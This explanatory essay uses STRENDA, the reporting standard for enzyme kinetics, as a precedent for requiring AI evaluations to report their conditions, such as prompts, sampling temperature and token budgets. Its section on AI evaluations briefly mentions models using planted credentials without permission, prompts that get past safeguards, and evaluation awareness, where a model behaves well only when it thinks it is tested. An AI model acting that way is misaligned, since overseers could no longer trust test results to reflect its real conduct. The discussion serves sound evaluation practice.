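# STRENDA, the reporting standard for enzyme data, as a precedent for mandatory reporting of AI evaluation conditions

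## Background: enzyme assays, the STRENDA lists and AI evaluations

STRENDA, short for Standards for Reporting Enzymology Data, is a list of the facts that should accompany any published measurement of an enzyme's activity. An international commission of scientists wrote the list and revises it, with support from the Beilstein-Institut, a foundation in Frankfurt. More than 60 biochemistry journals recommend the list to their authors, according to the Beilstein-Institut's *Guidelines*, though recommending it is weaker than requiring it. How fast an enzyme works depends on temperature, acidity and many other conditions, so a rate published without them is hard to interpret and harder to compare with other rates.

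Tests of AI models are somewhat similar, because a model's score depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget that the testers gave it as well as on the model itself. If regulators, journals or developers wanted to require a list of test conditions and raw data with published AI results, STRENDA would be one of the precedents to look at.

### What an enzyme assay measures

An enzyme is a biological catalyst, nearly always a protein. It speeds up a particular chemical reaction and is unchanged at the end, so one molecule can catalyze the reaction many times a second. The compound an enzyme acts on is called its substrate, and the compound it makes is called the product. Hexokinase, for example, attaches a phosphate group to the substrate glucose.

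An enzyme assay is a laboratory procedure that measures how fast an enzyme works under stated conditions. The experimenter dissolves a little enzyme and much more substrate in a buffer (a solution that keeps the acidity steady), holds the mixture at one temperature and measures the product as it builds up. The raw data form a progress curve, which is a plot of product against time. The experimenter takes the slope at the start of this curve, called the initial rate, before the substrate runs down, the product begins to interfere or the enzyme loses activity. The experimenter then repeats the measurement at other substrate concentrations and finds the curve that best fits all the initial rates. Readers of the paper usually see the two or three parameters that define this fitted curve rather than the progress curves themselves.

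For a great many enzymes the equation of that curve is the one that bears the names of Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten:

v = kcat[E][S] / (Km + [S])

Here v is the initial rate, [E] the concentration of enzyme and [S] the concentration of substrate. The turnover rate kcat is the largest number of substrate molecules that one enzyme molecule can convert per second. Km, the Michaelis constant, is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme runs at half that maximum. Many papers give Vmax, the maximum rate for the whole sample, instead of kcat. kcat is Vmax divided by the enzyme concentration (McDonald and Tipton, 2022, *Parameter Reliability and Understanding Enzyme Function*).

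An enzyme with a kcat of 100 per second and a Km of 2 millimolar (mM, thousandths of a mole per litre) has a rate per enzyme molecule of 100 × [S] / (2 + [S]). At 0.5 mM substrate, the rate is 100 × 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 per second. At 2 mM, the Km, it is 50 per second, half the maximum. At 18 mM it is 100 × 18 / 20, or 90 per second. The curve then flattens, and reaching 99 per second takes 198 mM.

If one laboratory assays this enzyme at a substrate concentration of 0.5 mM and another at 18 mM, the first will publish a rate of 20 per second and the second 90. Neither has made a mistake, and both results are reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats either assay under the same conditions will get the same figure. But the two figures are not comparable, because the difference between them comes entirely from the assay conditions. If both papers state the substrate concentration, a reader who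 knows the Km can calculate the same kcat of 100 per second from either figure (20 × 2.5 / 0.5 and 90 × 20 / 18). If the papers leave it out, a reader may conclude that one laboratory had a better enzyme.

The equation accounts for substrate concentration, but other conditions, such as temperature and acidity (pH), change kcat and Km themselves. This is why McDonald and Tipton call kcat and Km parameters rather than strict constants. Most assays run at 30 °C, but some older studies used 25 °C or an unspecified "room temperature". The pH alters the electrical charges on the enzyme and its substrate, and experimenters often choose a pH that suits the experiment, regardless of the pH in the living cell. McDonald and Tipton cite work on rat muscle hexokinase at pH 6.0 and on glucokinase, a related enzyme from rat liver, at pH 8.0.

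The buffer's ions also affect the enzyme, apart from setting the pH. Phosphate and potassium ions activate some enzymes and inhibit others. Purified glutamate dehydrogenase is stable in phosphate buffer but not in Tris, another common buffer. Tris also inhibits one of the enzymes that make carbamoyl phosphate.

Doubling the enzyme concentration should double the rate, leaving the rate per unit of enzyme unchanged, and usually it does. But some enzymes consist of several subunits that can separate into a form with a different activity, and a trace of irreversible inhibitor in the substrate can inactivate a small amount of enzyme while barely affecting a large amount. McDonald and Tipton therefore want authors to state that they have checked that the rate is proportional to enzyme concentration. Most enzymes also need a second substrate, B, and the maximum observed rate is then kcat / (1 +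 KmB/[B]), where KmB is the Michaelis constant for B. When the concentration of B equals its Km, the example enzyme has a maximum observed rate of 50 per second instead of 100.

Results can also differ because laboratories count different things. Some authors count whole enzyme molecules and others count subunits, which can make a fourfold difference to kcat for an enzyme with four subunits. In the carbamoyl phosphate reaction, a laboratory that measures the by-product ADP will report twice the activity of one that measures carbamoyl phosphate, because each round of the reaction yields two molecules of ADP but only one of carbamoyl phosphate.

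### How STRENDA began

A minimum-information standard is a list of the facts that must accompany a result so that others can interpret, check and reuse it. The review *Data integration in biological research* says that such lists generally specify what a report must contain but not its technical format. An early example, from 2001, covers microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Kettner, who coordinates the STRENDA Commission for the Beilstein-Institut, writes in *How to publish reusable enzymology data?* that many other disciplines followed.

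The databases that collect kinetic values from published papers made it clear that enzymologists were reporting assay conditions incompletely. *Standards for Reporting Enzyme Data* (Tipton, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) gives typical examples: assays at "room temperature"; assays in phosphate buffer at pH 7.2, with no mention of the buffer's concentration or the ion paired with the phosphate; and assays by a modification of someone else's method, with the modification not described. This most affects people who build computer models of metabolism, because they need values for many enzymes at once and have to take them from laboratories that worked under different conditions.

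In 2003 the first of a series of Beilstein symposia on standard conditions for characterising enzymes brought some of these scientists together. By the account of the Beilstein-Institut, they generally agreed that the field needed data standards, and a working group formed afterwards, which constituted itself in Frankfurt in 2004 as the STRENDA Commission. (Tipton and colleagues date the Commission to 2003, as do some of its own documents.)

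### What the lists contain

The current lists are version 1.8, which the Commission approved on 30 November 2021. Level 1A covers the experiment and Level 1B the results. A Level 2, on conditions suited to particular organisms, exists only as a preliminary draft.

The STRENDA Commission's *STRENDA Guidelines Level 1A* (2021) start with the identity of the enzyme. Authors give its accepted name and EC number (a code for the type of reaction it catalyses), the balanced reaction equation, the number of subunits, the protein's sequence or an accession number for it, and the species and strain. Further entries cover the tissue, the organelle and the isoenzyme, meaning which of several natural variants the authors used. The isoenzyme matters because samples of an enzyme can differ, even when laboratories buy it purified. McDonald and Tipton point out that some horse livers contain a good deal of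 a variant of alcohol dehydrogenase with different kinetics.

The next items cover the enzyme's preparation: its commercial source or purification procedure, its purity and the criterion used to judge it, and any artificial change, such as a shortened protein or a tag added to help with purification. Purification can also alter an enzyme unintentionally. One standard procedure for fructose-bisphosphatase clipped the protein, which shifted the pH at which it works best. McDonald and Tipton report that some early simulations of metabolism apparently used data from enzymes with this kind of damage.

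Storage has a separate block that covers temperature, freezing method, pH (and the temperature at which it was measured), buffer, salts, additives and enzyme concentration. A statement about activity lost in storage is optional.

Authors then report the assay conditions: the temperature, the pH and how they measured it, the pressure if it was not atmospheric, the buffer with its concentration and counter-ion, the metal salts, the identity and purity of every other component, the range of substrate concentrations, the enzyme concentration and the total ionic strength. They also explain how they established that the rates were initial rates and, if they have the evidence, that the rate rises in proportion to the enzyme concentration. For an established method, they may cite an earlier paper as long as they describe any changes they made to the method. The new paper should still give the temperature,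 the pH and any unusual pressure, even if the earlier one did.

The Beilstein-Institut's prose version of the rules also covers experiments that find no activity. Authors should avoid the phrase "not detectable" and estimate the smallest activity their assay could have picked up.

The STRENDA Commission's *STRENDA Guidelines Level 1B* (2021) covers the reporting of results. Authors state how many times they reproduced the measurement and what, if anything, changed between repeats, such as the enzyme preparation, the staff or the laboratory. They give a measure of precision, such as a standard error or confidence limits, and specify whether their figures refer to the subunit or the whole molecule. They name the equation they fitted, the fitting method and any alternative models they considered, and they report kcat, Km and the other parameters with units. The Commission advises against using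 the IC50, a popular measure of the inhibitor concentration that halves an enzyme's activity, because it can shift with the substrate concentration and the type of inhibition and so has no consistent meaning.

Only one entry in Level 1B covers raw data, and it begins with "preferably". The Commission recommends but does not require that authors deposit their measured data, such as the time course of product concentrations, in an open and structured form so that others can reanalyse them. It added this recommendation only in the 2021 revision.

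For the example enzyme, the core of both lists would fit into a short paragraph. An imaginary report might describe a recombinant enzyme with a purification tag, more than 95% pure by gel electrophoresis. The assay might be run at 30 °C and pH 7.5 in 100 mM HEPES-KOH buffer with 5 mM magnesium chloride, using substrate from 0.2 to 20 mM and enzyme at 10 nanomolar, with initial rates measured over the first minute. The report might then give a kcat of 100 ± 4 per second per subunit and a Km of 2.0 ± 0.2 mM, both from a least-squares fit of the Michaelis–Menten equation to measurements on three separate preparations. Tipton and colleagues do not think this is much to ask, and add that papers quite commonly lack some of it.

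The Level 1A list "defines data that are recommended" for the methods section, while Level 1B defines data that are "required" to allow a quality check. The word "required" can mislead, because it describes what a complete set of data contains and not a condition of publication. Tipton and colleagues expressly state that the Commission has no role in forcing scientists to use its data form before they can publish.

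### What STRENDA leaves to others

STRENDA aims for complete and validated data sets that scientists can review, reuse and verify, according to the Beilstein-Institut's *STRENDA* page. The Commission does not tell anyone how to run an assay, and it does not grade the quality of the data.

Tipton and colleagues keep to this even when they think a method is poor. Many enzymologists still read Km and the maximum rate off a double-reciprocal plot, which turns the Michaelis–Menten curve into a straight line. Tipton and colleagues say this is well known to be the least accurate procedure in use. Researchers following the lists nevertheless only have to state which procedure they used, because Tipton and colleagues would rather have the less reliable values on record than censor them.

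The alternative would be for everybody to run assays the same way. Bisswanger (2014), in *Enzyme assays*, considers standard temperatures, pH values and concentrations desirable, but finds that enzymes differ too much for any one set of conditions to suit them all. Clinical laboratories are an exception. Their results must be comparable between laboratories so that a doctor can compare a patient's value with the normal range. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry therefore publishes reference procedures that fix every detail of the assay for certain diagnostically important enzymes.

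The idea came up again at the Commission's meeting in November 2024, during discussion of a sister list for biocatalysis, the use of enzymes to make chemicals. *Minutes of the 20th STRENDA Meeting* (Kettner, 2024) records that one member found the amount of information experimenters would have to report "massive" and suggested that they could use standard reaction mixtures instead of developing and describing their own. Some other members objected that this would limit the freedom to experiment. Another added that if everyone used the same mixture, its pitfalls might go unnoticed.

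### How STRENDA DB works

Since the end of 2016 the Beilstein-Institut has also offered STRENDA DB, a free online database that checks enzyme data for completeness against the lists and stores them. Swainston, Baici and colleagues (2018) describe how it works in *STRENDA DB*. An author registers, ideally while still preparing the paper, and enters the materials, methods, assay conditions and results in a web form. The software checks that the author has filled in all the fields the lists require and that the entries are formally correct, for example that a pH is within the possible range. It displays a detailed warning wherever something is missing.

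The entries have three layers. A "manuscript" holds one or more "experiments", each on a single protein, and an experiment holds one or more "datasets". Each dataset ties one set of assay conditions to the results obtained under them, so an author cannot enter a kcat without its conditions. Different concentrations of the same substrate stay within one dataset, since the kinetic parameters already summarise their effect. A new temperature, pH or substrate requires a new dataset. Swainston and colleagues give the example of yeast pyruvate kinase 1 assayed at each pH from 3 to 9, which makes one experiment with seven datasets. The author describes the assay once, then copies it and changes the pH. A comparison with pyruvate kinase 2 needs a second experiment, because the protein is different. The form also adapts to earlier entries, so fields for inhibition results open only if the assay conditions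 include an inhibitor.

Once the compulsory fields are complete, the author receives a registry number, a DOI (a permanent identifier that others can cite) and a PDF fact sheet of everything in the entry. The author can submit the fact sheet to the journal with the manuscript. The data stay private until the article has passed peer review and been published.

These checks cover only completeness. Swainston and colleagues write that the database "makes no judgment on the scientific quality", and reviewers still have to decide whether the experiment was sound. In 2018 they were considering somewhat more sophisticated checks. The software could warn an author whose reported Km lies outside the range of substrate concentrations in the experiment, or whose reported rate would use up all the substrate within seconds. Such warnings could catch thousandfold mistakes in units, which Swainston and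 colleagues say are not uncommon.

STRENDA DB does not accept raw data. Its *Help Overview* (version 1.4.0, 2025) lists progress curves and time-course data among the features not yet available. Recherche Data Gouv's *Standards for Reporting Enzymology Data (StrendaDB)*, in the French national catalogue of repositories, also notes that users cannot upload raw data. In September 2025, a member of the Commission asked about time courses as a future extension. According to Kettner (2025), *Minutes of the 21st STRENDA Meeting*, the project had the budget for a developer but had not found one. An author who wants to follow the "preferably" in Level 1B therefore has to deposit the progress curves elsewhere and cite the location.

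The database is also small. In August 2025, almost nine years after its release, it held 115 published datasets, and 31 more were waiting, mostly for their articles to appear. By comparison, a rough estimate in Kettner's 2024 minutes puts the number of enzymology papers at 3,000 a year.

### What an AI evaluation is

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI model tasks or put it in situations, record what it does and turn the record into a finding, usually a number. The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can now hold a conversation, write code and operate other software.

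Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 200 programming problems, each with automatic checks that only a correct solution should pass. The testers give the model the problems and run the checks on its answers. If 130 answers pass, the score is 65%.

That figure depends on more than the model. On its own, a language model only turns input into output. To let it work at a problem over many steps, testers place it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. For a programming problem, the scaffold might run the model's code, return the error messages and let the model try again. The testers also write the instructions, decide how many attempts the model gets and how much computing it may use, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. Elicitation is the general name for this effort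 to draw out what a model can do. Any of these choices can change the score, and each is, like the pH of an assay, a condition of the test rather than a property of the thing tested.

A transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did during a test. Testers compute the score from the transcripts, much as an enzymologist calculates a kcat from progress curves. Developers usually publish scores in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which describes a model and the tests they ran on it. Government institutes, academic groups and private firms also run their own evaluations and publish them separately.

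A capability test measures what a model can do when it makes a full attempt, such as how many of 100 deliberately vulnerable practice computers it can break into. A safety test measures what the model does when it has a chance to cause harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. Testers might send it 500 requests for help with a crime and count the refusals, or leave a password where the model can find it and check whether the model uses it without permission.

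The difference affects how testers design a test and how readers should interpret the result. In a capability test, the testers want the model's best performance, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers elicited its abilities poorly. In a safety test, they may want its ordinary behaviour, which calls for prompts like those of real users, or its worst, which calls for a search for any prompt that gets past the safeguards. Safety testers must also consider evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested may not do so otherwise. The two kinds of test overlap, because developers measure some capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, to decide whether a model is safe to release.

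## Recommended, required or enforced: what happened to STRENDA and similar checklists

People can mean different things when they call a reporting list "mandatory". A journal may recommend the list and leave authors free to ignore it. It may require the list, so that omitting an item breaks a rule even if nobody notices. It may have an editor, a referee or a program check papers against the list. Or it may refuse to review or print a paper that fails. A journal can require a list for years without checking whether authors follow it, and a program can check data even for journals that require nothing.

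More than 60 journals recommend the STRENDA lists. *An empirical analysis of enzyme function reporting for experimental reproducibility* (Halling, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2018) states that none of the recommending journals, then more than 50, enforced them. All eight authors sit on the STRENDA Commission or coordinate it, so they were well placed to know. STRENDA DB checks only the data that authors choose to enter, and it can withhold only its own registry number from an incomplete entry. *Recommendations for performing measurements of apparent equilibrium constants of enzyme-catalyzed reactions* (Goldberg, Giessmann and colleagues, 2023), an addendum to the lists, states that STRENDA "does not aim at policing authors".

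The Commission's wording has softened. The title of Level 1A used to begin "Required Data for the Methods Section", according to MIBBI's *Standards for Reporting Enzymology Data* (2008), an entry in an online portal of minimum-information checklists. Level 1A now only recommends these data.

### What journals tell their authors

The Beilstein-Institut names the Journal of Biological Chemistry as one of STRENDA's adopters. The journal's advice on enzyme data is in *Collecting and presenting data*, a page from its publisher, the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB). Papers with kinetic data "should include" the enzyme's identity, preparation and purity, the assay conditions, and anything else a reader needs to judge whether the results are reproducible. The page refers authors to the STRENDA lists for "more details and suggestions to keep in mind". Authors "can" submit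 datasets to STRENDA DB, and the journal encourages them to show examples of some of their raw data. They may depart from any of the page's best practices if they explain why.

The journal is stricter than STRENDA about how authors estimate kcat and Km. Authors should fit the curve directly and justify any use of the inaccurate straight-line plots, while STRENDA only calls for them to name their method.

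The Beilstein Journal of Organic Chemistry is a more telling case, because it does not require authors to use the STRENDA lists even though the Beilstein-Institut, which supports STRENDA, pays all of its publication costs. Its *Instructions for Authors* do go a step beyond recommendation, because reports of kinetic data "must fully describe" the enzyme and the experimental conditions. But the journal does not define a full description by reference to the lists. It recommends STRENDA DB and says that the database's fact sheet "should" accompany the paper as supporting information.

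The same journal does require every author to include a data availability statement, but not to share the data. Authors can comply with a ready-made sentence saying that additional data are not shared, although the journal discourages such statements.

Biochemistry, another adopter, has singled out the database accession number. According to ACS Axial, a site of the American Chemical Society, the journal has a guideline that "asks" authors to give one for each protein they study. At the STRENDA Commission's meeting in November 2024, one member, Frank Raushel, described this as a requirement. UniProt, a large protein database, scans the published papers for the accession numbers by computer and links them to its own entries.

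These are only three journals, and others may well be stricter. But the Commission does not seem to know of one that requires submission to its database, STRENDA DB. At the 2024 meeting, Johann Rohwer said submission needed to become compulsory, and Ulrike Wittig answered that this would take a community initiative. Kettner's minutes record no mention of a journal that already required it.

### What published papers leave out

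Halling and colleagues checked 11 enzyme papers, including their supplementary files, against the STRENDA lists. Every paper lacked at least some information that the team judged critical for repeating the work. To select the papers, they worked backwards from an arbitrary recent date through two leading journals and took every paper with a significant amount of enzyme work, six from one journal and five from the other. They did not think the papers unusual, so they did not name them in print, but they gave the references to the editors and referees in confidence.

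Some of the gaps would stop anyone from repeating the assay. One group stated the amounts of DNA and enzyme it had mixed but not the volume, so a reader cannot work out the concentrations. The same group gave another result in nanomoles per second without stating how much enzyme was present, which makes the number meaningless. A second group used an undescribed "reaction buffer" and a "saturating concentration" of substrate, without giving the concentration or any evidence that the enzyme was saturated. Another methods section omitted the number before "mM ascorbic acid".

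Other gaps are harder to see. One assay contained 100 mM sodium formate in an acetate buffer at pH 3.6. Acetate buffers rather weakly at that pH and formate buffers well, so the formate would largely set the pH of the mixture. A reader cannot tell whether the experimenters adjusted the pH before or after adding the formate. If they adjusted it before, the enzyme was working at a pH well above the reported 3.6.

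One paper did not include its raw data. The experimenters implied that they had followed each reaction over time, but they based most of their kcat and Km values on a single time point. Their rates fitted the Michaelis–Menten curve rather poorly, and Halling and colleagues suspect that the reactions did not stay linear for as long as the calculation assumed. They say a better analysis would need the raw time courses.

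The most common omission was the buffer's counter-ion, the ion that balances the charge of the buffer compound, which five of the 11 papers did not report. Four did not give the substrate concentrations. Halling and colleagues also checked three older papers by members of their own team and found the same kinds of fault. A 2004 study of a sugarcane enzyme, co-written by Rohwer, did not specify the assay temperature.

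The finding that all 11 papers had omissions may be less bad than it sounds, because a single omission was enough for a paper to count, and Halling and colleagues agree that some omissions are more serious than others. They did not try to repeat any of the experiments, so nobody knows how many attempts would have failed because of the missing information.

Halling and colleagues' second sample is larger and easier to interpret. It consists of the 100 most recent papers, as of September 2017, from the ten journals that supply the most data to SABIO-RK, a database whose curators copy kinetic values out of published papers by hand. Halling and colleagues counted a few specific omissions in these papers.

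| Omission | Papers (%) |
|---|---|
| No enzyme concentration | 45 |
| "Tris buffer" with no counter-ion | 22 |
| No substrate concentrations | 11 |
| No temperature | 11 |
| Only "room temperature" | 5 |
| No pH | 4 |
| No information on the buffer | 3 |

The kcat values in the 45% may still be correct, because authors normally divide by the enzyme concentration before they report a kcat. But without the concentration, a reader cannot check that the rate was still proportional to the amount of enzyme. A missing temperature is a more serious omission, because readers cannot correct for it.

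The true rates of omission may be higher, because the 100 papers had already passed a filter. SABIO-RK's curators cannot use a paper that gives kinetic parameters without units or only as relative values, and two of the 11 papers in the first sample had this fault.

It is unclear whether the journals' recommendation made any difference. The Beilstein-Institut's *Journals* names seven of the ten journals as adopters, including the Journal of Biological Chemistry, Biochemistry and the Biochemical Journal, so these omissions were common in a group of journals that mostly recommend the lists. But Halling and colleagues do not split the results by journal, and the Beilstein-Institut gives no adoption dates, so some of the papers, which date back to 2008, may have appeared before their journal adopted the lists. Reporting might also have been worse without them. The closest evidence of a trend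 is an earlier analysis by the SABIO-RK team, which Halling and colleagues cite as an indication that such omissions were not becoming less frequent.

### The case for software

Halling and colleagues conclude that authors and journals will not widely apply paper guidelines, and that a computer should do the checking. One reason they give is that the necessary information depends on the experiment. An assay with two substrates needs a concentration for each, and a temperature study needs an account of how the experimenters handled the pH as the buffer warmed. An electronic form can cover cases that a simple checklist cannot, because it can open different fields for different experiments.

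They also argue that people are bad at spotting missing details. Referees naturally focus on whether the work is interesting and whether the results support the conclusions, so they can easily overlook a missing number, as the team's own papers show. An editor who had handled biochemistry papers for nearly 50 years agrees in FEBS Network's *Making enzyme data fully accessible*. Some faults are obvious to an expert, such as an acetate buffer at pH 7, but checking every detail takes more time than a journal can reasonably ask of a referee. The editor therefore recommends having STRENDA DB check the data before authors submit the manuscript.

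Kettner, one of the eight authors, later estimated that the software would catch about 80% of the missing items in the 11 papers. The estimate is based on finished papers, not on a count of what authors did when they used the form, and it comes from people who help to run the database. According to their own table, the form captures the counter-ion only if the author follows the help text. In 2018 it could not accept initial rates, results from a single time point, or measurements from the first instants of a reaction, all of which occurred in the 11 papers.

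A completeness check also cannot detect a value that is present but wrong. STRENDA DB asks for the final pH of the assay. If the experimenters who used formate had measured the pH too early, they could have entered 3.6 and passed the check.

### How many authors use the database

The software has been available long enough to judge voluntary uptake, and very few authors have used it. Prešern and Goličnik (2023), in *Enzyme Databases in the Era of Omics and Artificial Intelligence*, counted 40 articles with data in STRENDA DB. The Commission's figure of 115 is for datasets, and one article can supply several.

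The right comparison depends on what counts as an enzymology paper. Wei, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the dark matter*, found over 19,700 articles from 2024 containing the phrase "enzyme kinetics" in Google Scholar, but many of these must contain no new measurements. Kettner's 2024 minutes give a much lower estimate of 3,000 papers a year, with only about 1,000 reporting a Km. Even at that lower rate, some 9,000 papers would have been published in the database's first nine years. If each of the 115 datasets came from a different paper, the database would have covered a little over 1% of them.

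The number of journals recommending the database has grown much faster than the number of deposits. A year after the Halling study, Kettner counted more than ten such journals. By September 2025 there were more than 30, according to Kettner's minutes of that year's meeting. Seven of them were added at once when the publisher Wiley-VCH changed its policy for a group of chemistry journals. The database gained only about seven public datasets between the two most recent meetings.

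The 2024 minutes mention many entries that authors had started and then abandoned. When Kettner wrote to them, they often did not reply, which Kettner took as a strong sign that they had only been trying out the form. Another member suggested writing to all authors who report a Km, but Kettner had already tried this for one publication without success.

The members discussed rewarding contributors, for example by making them co-authors of a paper, and making deposit less work. EnzymeML, a file format for enzyme data, can hold the original time courses along with the conditions, and an automatic upload from it to STRENDA DB was at the top of Kettner's list in 2025. But the format and the database do not match exactly, since STRENDA DB collects more information on methods. Wei and colleagues also describe the adoption of EnzymeML as limited too.

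Editors or funders would have to make reporting compulsory. Raushel told the 2024 meeting that editors were reluctant even to require a statement that authors had put their data in a repository. Kettner replied that this was changing because funders had begun to require it. In their 2025 review, *Advances in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Enzyme Kinetic Parameters*, Malli, Vasyutyn and Kim still describe the use of the STRENDA standards as limited and at the discretion of researchers.

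The missing conditions cause trouble for people who train machine-learning models on published kinetic values. When databases hold several values for the same enzyme and substrate, often without the temperature or pH, some modellers take the highest and others an average. Malli and colleagues point out that this can erase real biological differences along with the noise.

A language model can gather facts scattered through a paper's text, tables and figures, but it does not remove the need for deposit because it cannot recover facts that the paper omits. Wei and colleagues built such a system, EnzyExtract, and ran it on 137,892 publications, which yielded 176,463 kcat values after they removed doubtful entries. They found that papers frequently omit any identifier for the protein's sequence. Only 92,286 of the entries, just over half, had enough identifying details to be labelled "high-confidence".

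### Where journals do compel

Strict rules on data are also uncommon in materials science. Hörmann, Myneni and colleagues (2026), in *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science*, read the policies of 171 journals from 17 publishers. Where they could, they took each publisher's three journals with the highest impact factors, the three that published the most and three at random. While 98% of the journals had a data policy, only 7% required authors to share all their research data publicly in every case. Another 11% required it for certain types of data, such as crystal structures. More than 60% did not mention data or code in their instructions to referees.

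Hörmann and colleagues give several reasons for this. Strict policies mean more work for authors, referees and editors. They can slow publication and reduce the number of accepted papers, which reduces revenue at journals that charge authors per article. In some branches of materials science, companies do much of the research and often cannot release their data, so a strict rule might stop them from publishing in the journals. Strict policies can also be harder to interpret. Two people classifying the same policy independently could find it harder to agree when the policy was complex or demanding.

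Protein structures are the major exception. A structure is essentially a list of the positions of a protein's atoms, which scientists work out from measurements such as how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. The Protein Data Bank has collected structures since the 1970s. By 2008 authors had to deposit both the atomic positions and the processed measurements behind them, so that others could check the positions against the measurements. The international consortium that runs the Data Bank coordinated this policy, and major publishers and funders supported it.

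Hörmann and colleagues credit the policy with making structural data substantially more available. Other scientists have validated published structures and sometimes improved them, and the collection made it possible to train the programs that now predict how proteins fold. However, Hörmann and colleagues give no figures from before and after the rule. The Data Bank was also more than 30 years old by 2008, so the rule may partly have formalized what researchers already did.

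The Journal of Biological Chemistry turns papers away over missing structural data, but not over missing enzyme kinetics data. Authors must deposit new structures in the appropriate data bank and submit a full validation report for each, and ASBMB warns that "no manuscript with structural data will be sent to review without such report". On the same page, it offers the STRENDA lists as suggestions.

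An editor can enforce the rule on structures without knowing anything about the protein, because someone else has already done the technical checking and the editor only has to confirm that the report is attached. Biochemistry's accession numbers are also easy to check, since a computer can find them. A rule like "Describe the experimental conditions fully" is harder to enforce, because someone has to read the paper and know what a full description would contain.

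STRENDA DB's registry number and fact sheet are this kind of token, but no journal sends back a paper that lacks one.

Enzyme kinetics may be a harder case. Nobody can print the positions of thousands of atoms in an article, so a structure is of little use to others until it is in a database. But a kcat and a Km fit in a table, so most readers will not notice that a deposit is missing. Structures also come in a fairly uniform format, while enzyme experiments vary so much that several of the 11 papers in the Halling study contained results that STRENDA DB could not have accepted. A journal that required a registry number for every enzyme paper would have to exempt such results or wait for the software to improve.

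Raw data are the hardest data to make authors share, even in fields with strong rules. For structures solved by electron microscopy, the Journal of Biological Chemistry requires the finished structural data but only "strongly encourages" authors to deposit the raw data. For microarrays, it says authors "should" put their data in a public database that follows MIAME, the minimum-information standard from 2001. That deposit would include the raw data for every chip, but the journal does not threaten to withhold review from authors who do not make it.

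## What counts as a condition of an AI evaluation

Enzymologists knew that temperature, pH and buffer ions affect an enzyme long before the STRENDA Commission included these conditions in Level 1A. AI testers are still finding out which settings affect a score, and by how much. An AI counterpart of Level 1A would have to start with the settings already known to matter, such as the wording of the prompt and the amount of memory on the computer the model works on.

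### Prompts and sampling

The prompt is the text the model receives. It contains the task, instructions on how to answer and sometimes a few solved examples. The wording can affect whether the model works through a problem before answering and whether it answers in a format the grading software can read.

Prompts can vary even for a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four widely used programs that each use a different prompt for it. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tried several prompts and sampling settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, the difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the prompt and settings stayed the same.

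Older models could be more sensitive to the choice of evaluation program. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, depending on which program the testers used.

Sampling settings control how a language model picks each successive token (a word or part of a word) from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. The temperature setting determines how often it picks a less likely candidate. At a temperature of 0, it should always pick the most likely one, so repeated runs should produce the same output. Epoch AI's four programs have default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

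In practice, scores vary between runs even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts of three models working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points at temperature 0. A published lead of two or three points may therefore be noise, so the number of runs belongs on the list of conditions along with the temperature.

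### Reasoning effort, tokens and attempts

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and testers can often set its length to low, medium or high. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. At medium effort, o3 failed to return seven of the 100 answers, and the Foundation counted these as wrong. At high effort it returned only 37, of which 82% were correct, so a tester who dropped the missing answers without saying so could have published a score of 82%. The Foundation left that result off its leaderboard because o3 had tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first.

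A token budget caps how much the model may read and write in one attempt. If the cap is too low, the model is cut off before it finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
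|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the budgets were already large. When the comparison starts from 1 million tokens, raising the budget to 10 million improves performance on them by about 25%, according to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times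 the usual one made almost no difference.

AISI also measures cyber skills by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

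A low cap can still be a sensible choice. AISI kept the 2.5-million cap for one series of tests because without it the models solved too many tasks for anyone to calculate a horizon. Results under the cap understate what the models can do, but they let AISI compare one model with another.

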